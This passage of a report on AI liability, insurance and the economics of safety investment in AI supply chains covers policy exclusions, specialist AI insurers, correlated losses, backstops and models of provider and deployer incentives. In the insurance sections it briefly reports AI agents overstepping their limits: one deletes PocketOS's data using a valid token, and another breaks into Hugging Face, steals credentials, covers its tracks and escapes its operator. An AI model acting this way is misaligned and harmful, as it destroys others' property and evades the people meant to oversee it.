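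Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers arguably helped to finance the criminals. Allen replies that insurers had no good way to check their customers' security, and wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI systems. The licensing proposal comes from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored Allen's paper, but Allen's explanation is consistent with Shavell's point that insurers cannot reward precautions they cannot observe.

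Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. If a vendor's contracts cap its liability at a year's fees, its insurer has little reason, even with better checking, to charge more for a product that could ruin the vendor's customers.

Insurance could still help with the joint test in the first section's example. If one insurer covered the shop, the orchestration vendor and the model provider, it would hold their combined stake of $50,000. It could make the $40,000 test a condition of cover, so the three firms would not have to negotiate. But they probably have different insurers.

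### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is silent (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Aon gives a similar figure for AI risks in general, but it is not clearly independent, because Aon staff co-wrote the report. AIUC also sells the alternative, which is explicit AI cover. Still, its conclusion that these risks are "largely unpriced" (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*) matters for safety, because companies can't lower their premiums by using AI carefully if those premiums don't reflect AI risk.

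Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the US market uses. Three of its optional exclusions took effect in January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
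| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability is the policy most businesses rely on when they injure someone or damage property. Its "personal and advertising injury" coverage includes defamation and some privacy claims. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods already sold or jobs already finished. Verisk's new general liability exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code (Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That definition includes an agent built on a language model.

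The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else conventionally could lose cover for a later claim on that job if the estimate contributed to it. The same would apply to the furniture shop whose agent gave the wrong instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall. With CG 40 47 in its policy, the shop would probably have to pay the injured visitor itself, if it had enough money.

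The AI exclusions in general liability policies change little for lost data or lost income, because insurers had already removed most digital losses from those policies when they created cyber insurance. The exclusions therefore mainly affect physical injuries, the harm for which people who have no contract with the defendant are most likely to win in court.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. According to Big “I”, it bars claims over the "actual or alleged" development, deployment or use of AI "by any person or entity". Allen points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. The exclusion also applies when someone other than the policyholder used the AI, which matters when several firms supply a system.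 If Railway had such a policy, its insurer could refuse a claim over a deletion that a customer's AI agent had ordered, even though Railway had not used AI.

### How many insurers use them

Adoption of generative AI exclusions is hard to measure. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The records covered the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. They are filings with regulators, not policies, so one insurer can account for dozens of them.

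State regulators have rarely rejected insurers' requests to exclude AI. The Information reported in April that they had approved more than 80% of these requests. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, found that they had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1% (Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*). Filings still awaiting a decision may explain most of the gap between the two approval rates.

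An insurer with approval to use the form doesn't have to use it. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's forms automatically but says it has no current plans to apply this exclusion. In July, Joe Lam, a vice-president at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

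Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, disagrees. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), and the company told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if those insurers imposed AI exclusions. Marsh represents buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it can also move a lot of business to other insurers.

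How an exclusion affects safety depends on who loses the cover. A large company that used to pay a flat premium now bears its own AI losses and has more reason to prevent them. A start-up with few assets may carry on uninsured, and its victims then lose the only source of money that could have compensated them.

### What insurers will cover, and what they check first

A small market has grown up to sell AI cover separately.

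| Seller | What it covers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model performing worse than an agreed standard | The model's performance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, fabricated output and regulatory breaches | The model's vulnerabilities, and the customer's risk management against international standards |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | Certification under its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter |
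| Testudo | Claims over AI output, including financial loss, injury and leaked data | Exposure to AI lawsuits, without "invasive" audits |

Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million of cover per customer, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. Those limits would be enough for most deployers, but not for the largest model providers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says that the billions of dollars of cover the largest model providers want is not available anywhere (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*).

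Armilla also declines some business, including anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health (Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026)). That would probably rule out the health app whose user had a stomach bleed. Testudo planned at its launch to insure companies that use vendors' AI, but not vendors that customise a model to build a product. Those vendors would need technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that a company was negligent in providing a product or service.

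AIUC's quarterly evaluations seem the best suited to composition failures, because an annual test soon goes out of date when a system's model, tools and permissions keep changing. They will help only if the evaluators connect the agent to the tools it actually uses. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it sells policies to the firms it certifies. An insurer that certifies too generously normally pays for it later in claims, but other insurers largely back the policies sold by AIUC, Armilla and Testudo, and would bear much of that cost.

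Many cyber insurers now explicitly cover some AI losses. Under typical new wording, a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and a transfer of money on a deepfake's instructions counts as fraud. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for AI claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* AXA XL's version excludes most deployers, because it covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

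The AI risks that insurers cover do not closely match the failures that occur. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and a companion paper checked the threats against 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, though it caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Drift may do more damage than the incident count suggests, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. The comparison also relies on marketing material, which may overstate what the policies cover.

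### Ten thousand linked losses

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers who have no loss can then pay for the few who do. Correlated losses hit many customers at once because those customers share a component. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The losses could be independent, or all 10,000 customers could depend on the same component, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and harming them all.

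| | Independent losses | Shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Usual year | About $100 million | $0 |
| Worst year in 100 | About $124 million | $10 billion |

With independent losses, the number of claims averages 100 a year with a standard deviation of about 10, and it would exceed 130 in fewer than one year in 500. An insurer with $200 million could pay its customers in almost any year. With the shared component, the same insurer would look extremely profitable until the component failed, and would then have only 2% of the money it owed.

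To keep its promise, the insurer would need $9.9 billion available at all times, on top of the $100 million a year it collects to cover the expected loss. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, that would cost $495 million a year, almost five times the expected loss. Each customer's premium would have to rise from about $10,000 to nearly $60,000, which a customer expecting to lose $10,000 a year is unlikely to pay.

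Kalinich made the same distinction to the *Financial Times* in 2025. Insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, Tom's Hardware reported, but they could not afford the "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" of an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The total could be the same, since 1,000 losses of $400,000 also add up to $400 million. The greater difficulty is that the insurer may not know which customers use the same component, or how many would claim.

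Real failures would be less uniform than the example, because customers use a component in different ways and some have backups. Insurers could absorb their share of the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, for instance. Allen argues that AI is more dangerous in this respect than ordinary software, where a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same product. This may overstate the difference, because in the LiteLLM attack, tampering with one ordinary software library exposed many companies' credentials at once.

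Customers can spread their risk by using models from several providers, although different models often make the same mistakes. Insurers limit what they pay for a single event, and some exclude failures that hit many customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the accumulation of such losses across many policyholders. Catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest to take on risks such as hurricanes, are one possible solution. They need a measurable trigger, such as wind speed, and nobody has agreed on one for AI. A trigger based on an outage or the withdrawal of a model may bear little relation to how much customers lose.

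Even when deployers are insured, the incentive to prevent losses may not reach the firm that made the component. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue the vendor, but the cap on the vendor's liability to that customer also limits what the insurer can recover.

### An agent with valid credentials

Policies written for human mistakes and human intruders can be hard to apply when an AI agent causes the loss. After the PocketOS deletion, a cyber policy would have been the obvious one to claim on. Many cyber policies cover unauthorised access, but the agent used a valid token. An insurer could argue that nobody had broken in, and PocketOS could reply that it had never authorised the agent to use that token for deletions. This dispute might not matter if the policy also covered "system failure", depending on how it defined the term.

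If the rental firms had sued PocketOS over their losses, alleging negligent service, technology E&O insurance should have covered the claim unless the policy excluded AI. Whether an exclusion applied would depend on its wording. Philadelphia Insurance has drafted one that excludes content created for others with generative AI, and a deletion may not count as content. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion bars claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, which would almost certainly include this one (National Law Review). Courts have yet to settle how far such exclusions reach, but they generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

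### An agent that attacks an outsider

The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face is in a better position. Most cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, according to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). They can pay for investigators, data recovery and lost business. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the agent's operator. Hugging Face did not want a long court fight with OpenAI, but an insurer might have been more willing to sue.

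The operator may find it harder to get its insurer to pay. Its cyber policy mainly covers its own systems, and its E&O policy normally pays only if someone alleges that the operator did something wrong. An agent's escape would not be enough to trigger the E&O policy if the operator had taken reasonable precautions. General liability insurance might cover a claim from a stranger, but the new exclusions could remove that coverage.

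Insurers also exclude deliberate harm, and an agent that steals credentials and covers its tracks appears to act deliberately. Stewarts argues that intent is a state of a human mind, so a court should look at what the company's people knew and did. This seems right, but an operator may still be denied cover if its staff ignored warnings or switched off safeguards.

Whether a policy counts a series of attacks as one event or several can matter as much as their total cost. Suppose an AI agent breaks into 20 companies, and each recovers $600,000 from the agent's operator. For each event, the operator pays the first $1 million and its insurer pays up to $10 million of the rest. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million of the $12 million total. If they count as 20 events, it pays nothing, because each one costs less than $1 million.

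### Should the government cover the largest losses?

Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover a catastrophe. The US did so for nuclear accidents with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and for terrorist attacks with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Supporters of a similar backstop for AI argue that private insurers would sell far more cover if they knew someone else would pay for a $10 billion failure. Victims would also depend less on the responsible firm being solvent.

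The main objection to a backstop is that it can make firms less careful. Suppose the law made the model provider liable for the whole $10 billion in the earlier example, and the provider could pay. A safeguard that removed the 1% risk would save the provider $100 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying for $20 million. If the government covered everything above the first $500 million without charge, the safeguard would save the provider only $5 million a year and would no longer be worth buying. Taxpayers would bear the other $95 million in average yearly losses. Leung and colleagues rate a government backstop as having the highest moral hazard of the six arrangements they compare.

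Allen claims that a government backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. The government would spend nothing in that case, but a free guarantee can make those it covers less careful long before anyone claims on it.

Allen proposes a design that would reduce the problem. As under Price-Anderson, the responsible firm and its insurers would pay first, the rest of the industry second and the government last. AIUC's report suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. In the example, the industry would pay the remaining $9.5 billion and the government nothing. If the provider's share of that $9.5 billion were 20%, the safeguard would save it $24 million a year in total, enough to justify spending $20 million. It would still refuse to spend $50 million, because most of the benefit would go to its competitors. Those competitors would, however, have a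 good reason to inspect its work, which they lack today.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs a backstop. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is developing, as one did for cyber risk. Allen's response is to prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. Waiting makes sense because, without that data, a government could price the risk no better than an insurer could.

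Any scheme would also need to define the event that triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under an exclusion for acts of war. Unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at a known plant on a known date, a flaw in a widely used model might show up as thousands of small claims in different industries. Insurers could pay many of them before anyone noticed the common cause.

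## Economic models of safety investment in an AI supply chain

Contracts, courts, regulators and insurers all affect how much of a loss each firm bears. Economists have modelled how much firms then choose to spend on safety when the result also depends on what other firms spend. Two older models, neither about AI, explain much of what happens in the newer ones.

### Shared gains and shared systems

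Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined teams, where the central problem arises when members divide what they jointly produce and nobody can observe how hard each of them works. Suppose two vendors split the savings from fewer failures equally, and a further $100 of testing by either one would save $150. The vendor that ran the tests would pay $100 and get back $75, so neither runs them.

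*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's result, explains why changing the split does not solve the problem. When testing is at the best level for the group, the last dollar that any vendor spends saves the group exactly one dollar. If one of three vendors spends a dollar less, the group loses that dollar of savings, but nobody knows who skimped. To deter all three, the contract has to cost each of them at least a dollar when this happens, or at least three dollars in total, but the vendors have only one dollar of lost savings to share.

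The group can avoid this problem by letting an outsider keep some of the money. Each member receives a fixed payment if the group reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. Shareholders who do none of the work can keep whatever is left, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains. A vendor that accepted such terms could lose a lot of money over someone else's mistake. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the remedy can fail when members dislike risk.

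Better information may also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a contract that divides everything the team produces among its members can usually lead them to put in the right effort if they can measure enough separate aspects of the result. Two measures would be enough for three vendors that each make one decision about effort. Joint logs might provide both by recording whether a request failed and where it first went wrong.

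How much each firm invests in safety also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. When efforts add up, only the firm with the most to gain per dollar of effort does any work, and the others free ride. The same happens when only the best safeguard counts, as with PocketOS, where one effective safeguard anywhere might have saved the data. When a system is only as reliable as its weakest part, no firm has a reason to do more than the least motivated one. In the first section's joint-test example, the shop had the most at stake and the model provider the least. If effort cost them the same, the shop would do all the work when efforts add up, but no firm would have a reason to do more than the provider when reliability depends on the weakest part.

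The best liability rule also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. When safety depends on their total effort, Varian would make the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply pay for all the others' losses, much as Calabresi proposed. That rule fails when safety depends on the weakest part, because a firm that expects full compensation has no reason to make its own part safe. A negligence rule works better in that case because every firm has to meet a standard of care to avoid paying.

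When a system's reliability depends on the firms' combined effort, the firm that moves first can sometimes benefit by doing nothing and leaving the work to the next one. The system is then no more reliable than if both firms had decided at the same time, and it may be less reliable. Model providers move first because they train a model before anyone builds on it.

### One provider and its competing customers

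*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The language model cuts the deployers' costs but occasionally causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The deployers bear the cost of accidents through penalties and reputational damage. The provider bears none of it directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

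The firms act in this order, and each anticipates the later steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. The provider negotiates an access fee with each deployer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety investment of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Investing in safety means collecting data and training the model on it. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

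a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's investment and k is the deployer's own. (Tsoy shifts n so that it starts at 1, which represents the model's safety before any extra training.) The cost with a perfectly trained model would be a, and b sets how much imperfect training adds. A larger β means that accidents fall faster as data accumulates.

Transferability, ρ, measures how well the provider's general data suits a deployer's particular task, on a scale from 0 to 1. When ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data are worth as much to a deployer as 10 units of its own. But the provider's data helps every deployer, including those that would get no benefit from another deployer's data.

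The provider and deployer negotiate a fee that divides the deployer's gain from using the model, after subtracting the costs of accidents and the deployer's safety work. Under a subscription, the provider's share equals its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Charging by the token, the small chunk of text that a language model processes, earns the provider less because it raises the deployer's cost of each sale. The deployer then sells less and its rivals sell more.

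### Why competing deployers may invest too much for the industry

In Tsoy's model, each deployer has a target for total safety investment and adds whatever is needed to reach it after the provider's contribution. The target depends on how much extra profit the deployer would earn by cutting its costs, some of which it would take from rivals.

In a market of four deployers, let substitutability be 0.5, on a scale where products near 0 hardly compete and products near 1 are almost interchangeable. If one deployer's safety work saves it $1 on each of the 1,000 units it sells, its profit rises by about $1,143. This exceeds the $1,000 saved because the deployer can also take customers from the other three. Their profits fall by $571 in total, so the industry gains only $571. Each deployer therefore has twice as much incentive to invest as would maximise the industry's profit. If β is 1, its target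 is about 41% above the level that would maximise industry profit.

Lower costs also lead to lower prices, which benefit consumers. When Tsoy includes this benefit, the same saving is worth about $1,286, so the four deployers invest slightly too little. Eight deployers would invest too much even by this broader measure.

Holmstrom found that competition between team members was useful only for the information it revealed. Deployers, by contrast, compete for customers, which pushes them to invest more in safety than they would if they decided together. Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer, though, because each new deployer reduces the others' sales. Lower sales mean smaller savings from a safer model, so every deployer aims for a lower level of safety.

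### Why the provider may invest too little

Suppose the four deployers still do some safety work themselves, and the provider's bargaining power and the transferability of its data are both 0.5. To put the result in dollars, assume a unit of safety data costs the provider $1,000 and a deployer $10,000, and each deployer's target is 50 units.

The provider's n units are worth √n units to each deployer. One more unit from the provider adds about 1/(2√n) to that value, which saves each deployer $5,000/√n and all four together $20,000/√n. The industry benefits from further investment until the combined saving falls to $1,000, the cost of a unit, which happens when √n = 20, or n = 400.

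The provider stops earlier because it pays the full $1,000 but gets only part of the saving. With subscriptions it gets half, or $10,000/√n, so it stops when √n is 10 and n is 100, which is 25% of the industry optimum. With token fees, every $7 the provider collects costs the deployer $8, so the provider's share is seven-eighths of a half, or 43.75%. It stops when √n is 8.75 and n is about 77, or 19% of the optimum.

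| | Provider's investment (n) | Worth to each deployer | Each deployer adds | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry optimum | 400 | 20 | 30 | $1.60 million |
| Subscription fees | 100 | 10 | 40 | $1.70 million |
| Token fees | 77 | 8.75 | 41.25 | $1.73 million |

The percentages do not depend on the assumed costs, as long as the deployers still invest. The provider's investment, as a fraction of the optimum, equals its share of the saving raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.5, that power is 2, so a share of 0.5 gives 25% of the optimum and a share of 0.4375 gives about 19%.

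The shortfall is large, but it makes no product less safe, because the deployers make up the difference. Four firms repeat work that the provider could have done once, which adds only 6% to 8% to total spending in this example. The danger is greater with many deployers, because the provider's work then benefits so many customers that they may stop doing their own. If the provider then does too little, nobody makes up the difference.

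The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more in safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately, after the provider has already invested. Under subscriptions, a provider with all the bargaining power would invest the optimal amount because it would keep the entire saving, but this would be expensive for its customers.

A legal minimum on the provider's safety investment could reduce the industry's costs. In the example, raising n from 77 to 400 would save the industry about $127,000 without changing the safety of the final products. Tsoy warns that too strict a minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

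### If the provider is liable, who pays?

In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and lets it negotiate over each deployer's safety work as well as the fee. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, neither investment nor profits change. Suppose a deployer expects accidents to cost it $10,000 a year, and a new law makes the provider pay $6,000 of that. The provider raises the deployer's fee by $6,000, which the deployer can afford because its accident costs have fallen by the same amount.

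This resembles Coase's argument that the legal rule did not affect how many cattle the rancher kept, and it depends on similarly favourable conditions. The provider must predict each deployer's accidents and set its fee to match, because if it charges everyone the same, careful deployers pay for careless ones, as they would with a flat insurance premium. Both firms must also be able to pay.

In the model, adding new liability, rather than shifting it between firms, gives the firms more reason to prevent accidents. It also adds some costs that no amount of safety data can remove, which reduce sales and therefore the return on safety work. Safety investment rises if the firms can prevent most of the added cost. Pass-through therefore weakens the case for suing one solvent firm rather than another, but not the case for letting victims sue at all.

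### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Another extension includes this harm, but that does not always raise the best level of investment, because safer models make production cheaper, which leads firms to sell more, and some accidents happen no matter how well a firm trains the model. Harm to third parties affects the firms' decisions only if it costs one of them money. In the first section's example, third parties bore half the expected loss, so a firm that invests too much from its industry's standpoint may still invest too little for society.

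The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that deployers are alike and that AI does not help any of them drive out the others. Because the paper is theoretical, its formulas predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in a real market.

The provider's data and the deployer's data both improve the same model, so the deployer can make up for what the provider leaves out. This is close to Varian's case in which efforts add up. A composition failure between two companies' agents may be closer to his case in which the weakest effort determines the outcome. Further training one of the two hiring agents that read "eligible" differently will not help unless someone finds out how the other uses the word. The deployer may then be unable to fix the problem, however much it spends.

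### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying result with a simpler model. A provider and one deployer first agree on how to split their revenue. The provider then sets an initial level of safety, which the deployer can raise. In the basic example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

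With an equal split and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives half of 0.50 and pays a cost of 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50, and makes only the deployer responsible. The provider can now invest nothing in safety, leave the deployer to reach 0.49 alone, and still earn half of 0.49, or 0.245. The deployer's profit falls to about 0.005, just enough for it to carry on, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

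Laufer and colleagues also let the firms change the revenue split to maximise their combined profit. The provider then does half the work, takes about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.37, while safety is again 0.49. This version is less convincing because the deployer would earn nothing and so have little reason to accept the split. But the effect also occurs with the equal split.

A drop of 0.01 hardly matters, but a lower floor can reduce safety further. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the level of the floor, so the product can lose almost a quarter of its safety. If the floor is below 0.375, the provider earns more by investing as it did before.

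The rule backfires because it changes how the deployer responds to the provider. Without the rule, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so if the provider does less, the product is less safe and brings in less revenue. With the rule, the deployer has to make up any shortfall below the floor, so the provider can do less. This is a version of the free riding that Varian found among firms that move first.

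Tsoy finds no such effect, mainly because the deployers in that model already make up any shortfall in safety without a rule. A minimum safety requirement below their target changes nothing, and one above it makes the products safer unless firms stop using the model. The provider also cannot shift work onto deployers without losing revenue, because it negotiates fees after it has invested, and a deployer with more work to do will pay less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on how to split revenue before anyone invests. Tsoy attributes the different results to that model's simplified cost formula and to its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining.

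Which model fits a market better depends on how deployers respond when a provider cuts back on safety. A deployer that tests its product against a fixed standard will probably do more safety work, as in Tsoy's model, while one with a fixed safety budget will do the same amount as before and end up with a less safe product. Neither paper has data on which kind of deployer is more common.

Regulating both firms can avoid the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1.0, each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and safety doubles. Both firms would prefer this deal even without a regulator, but each could earn more by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 combinations of safety floors and revenue splits in a version of the model where firms invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when the floor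 was just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the deployer.

The EU AI Act regulates both kinds of firm, but it places heavier duties on the company that builds a high-risk system than on the provider of an ordinary AI model. If the Act requires less safety than the market would have produced, AI model providers in the backfiring model could respond by investing less in safety. If it requires more, both economic models predict safer products, unless the rules are so strict that firms leave the market.

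## Who pays for safety work on combined systems

Companies can make money from some kinds of safety work much more easily than from others. A firm that sells software for monitoring AI agents can refuse to supply anyone who doesn't pay. But if it finds a weakness in a protocol that thousands of companies use and publishes a fix, it can't charge them all for the benefit.

### What a firm can sell and what it gives away

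Composition safety is the research, testing and engineering meant to prevent composition failures. Some of this work is sold as a product or improves one, and some of it helps everybody.

| Work | Who benefits | What the firm that pays gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and monitoring products | Customers who buy them | Sales |
| Testing its own integrations | The firm, its customers and people their systems affect | Fewer failures and more loyal customers |
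| Tests across several vendors' products | Everyone who uses or is affected by the combination | Its own share of the avoided losses |
| Shared incident data | Firms that might make the same mistake | Other firms' data, if they share it |
| Protocol security | Everyone who uses the protocol | More demand for products that rely on it |
| Basic research | Anyone who can use the results | Reputation, recruits and a head start |

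Sharing incident data is probably the hardest safety work to fund out of profit. A company that publishes the details of an accident helps its competitors avoid similar ones and may give plaintiffs evidence. Near misses are even less likely to become public, because nobody outside the company knows about them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. An agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails may show other companies what to guard against before anyone gets hurt.

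Companies sometimes pay for work that benefits everybody, usually because it helps them sell something else. A cloud company might give away a security tool because customers who trust their agents will rent more computing power to run them.

### The case for relying on profit

Deployers want systems that work, so a bank won't buy an agent that misreads other companies' messages. Tests that protect the bank will often protect third parties too. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), says the banks, security start-ups and other organisations joining it are asking how to verify agents' actions and who is accountable for them (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

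Vendors can also reuse tests. In the first section's example, the orchestration vendor had $15,000 at stake and would not pay $40,000 for a joint test. If one test covered ten similar shops using the same combination of products, the vendor would have $150,000 at stake. It would pay for the test on its own, even if the test cost $60,000, and third parties would be protected without paying anything.

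Some companies own several layers, so fewer firms have to bargain. SpaceX, for example, now has both the Grok models and the Cursor coding agent. In the example of the shops, a company that owned both the model and the orchestration layer would have $25,000 at stake for each shop and would need to persuade only the shop. Where ownership stays divided, rivals can fund common standards because a protocol that nobody trusts hurts them all.

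This argument is strong for popular combinations of products. It is weaker for unusual ones, where a vendor can't spread the cost of a test over many customers, and for agents that choose new tools while they run. It also holds only if the tests deployers want would catch harm to outsiders. A shop has an obvious reason to check that its agent doesn't refund too much, but less reason to check that it never charges a stranger's card.

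### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. OpenAI and the payments company Block also donated projects. All three became Platinum members, alongside Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

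*Members*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), lists dues of $350,000 for Platinum members and $200,000 for Gold members that already belong to the Linux Foundation. AAIF's announcements up to October 2026 name eight Platinum and 50 Gold members, which comes to $12.8 million a year at those prices. About 195 Silver members, paying between $5,000 and $75,000 each, would add at least another $1 million. These totals are estimates from list prices. There is no public sign of how much of the money goes to safety, and dues also have to pay for things like staff and events.

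The Agentic AI Foundation has chosen relevant problems to work on. Its *Working Groups* describes one group on handoffs between agents and another on tracing what agents do across different companies' systems. A shared way to trace actions could have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face find the source of their breach sooner. A third group is developing security practices and ways to test agents against attack.

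The most visible results so far mainly make agents more useful. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic launched MCP Apps, which lets tools show dashboards and forms inside a conversation (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). In July, a new version of MCP made the protocol easier to run across many servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* counts this among the release's most important changes.

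MCP's maintainers have also been working on a security problem with how programs connect. Developers normally register an application with a service before the two exchange data. MCP lets programs connect without registering in advance, so an attacker can trick a user into granting access. Nalley, who chairs AAIF's board and works for AWS, reported in February that the maintainers were considering registries of trusted software, documents that identify each program, and tests of whether products follow the standard. Every company that uses MCP would benefit from these fixes, including those that paid nothing.

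AAIF is less than a year old, and standards take time. The larger concern is who decides what it works on. Platinum members have full voting rights, and Gold members elect representatives to the board. Consumer Reports, which could speak for people harmed by other companies' agents, joined in May as an Associate member (Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026)). Associates pay nothing and can join technical discussions but cannot vote.

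### Paying to secure free software

Rivals have also paid for open-source security. In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for it (Linux Foundation, 2026). Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent, so the money came from five corporate groups. AWS said it gave $2.5 million, which would fit an equal split among the five.

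Two Linux Foundation projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. AWS credits it with helping the Rust Foundation introduce Trusted Publishing, which lets developers release software packages using short-lived credentials instead of stored passwords. Firms still have to adopt the safeguards that donors fund. PyPI had offered Trusted Publishing since 2023, but BerriAI was still using stored passwords when criminals attacked its LiteLLM software a few days after the March announcement.

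The $12.5 million in grants is also small compared with the damage from one criminal campaign. It is about 6% of the cost of cleaning up after TeamPCP's attacks, using the low end of the Australian police estimate, $200 million.

Some of the money goes towards easing a burden that AI companies helped to create. AI tools now find flaws so quickly that free software maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't keep up with the reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. The donors are therefore paying part of a cost they helped impose on others, although nobody has worked out how large a part.

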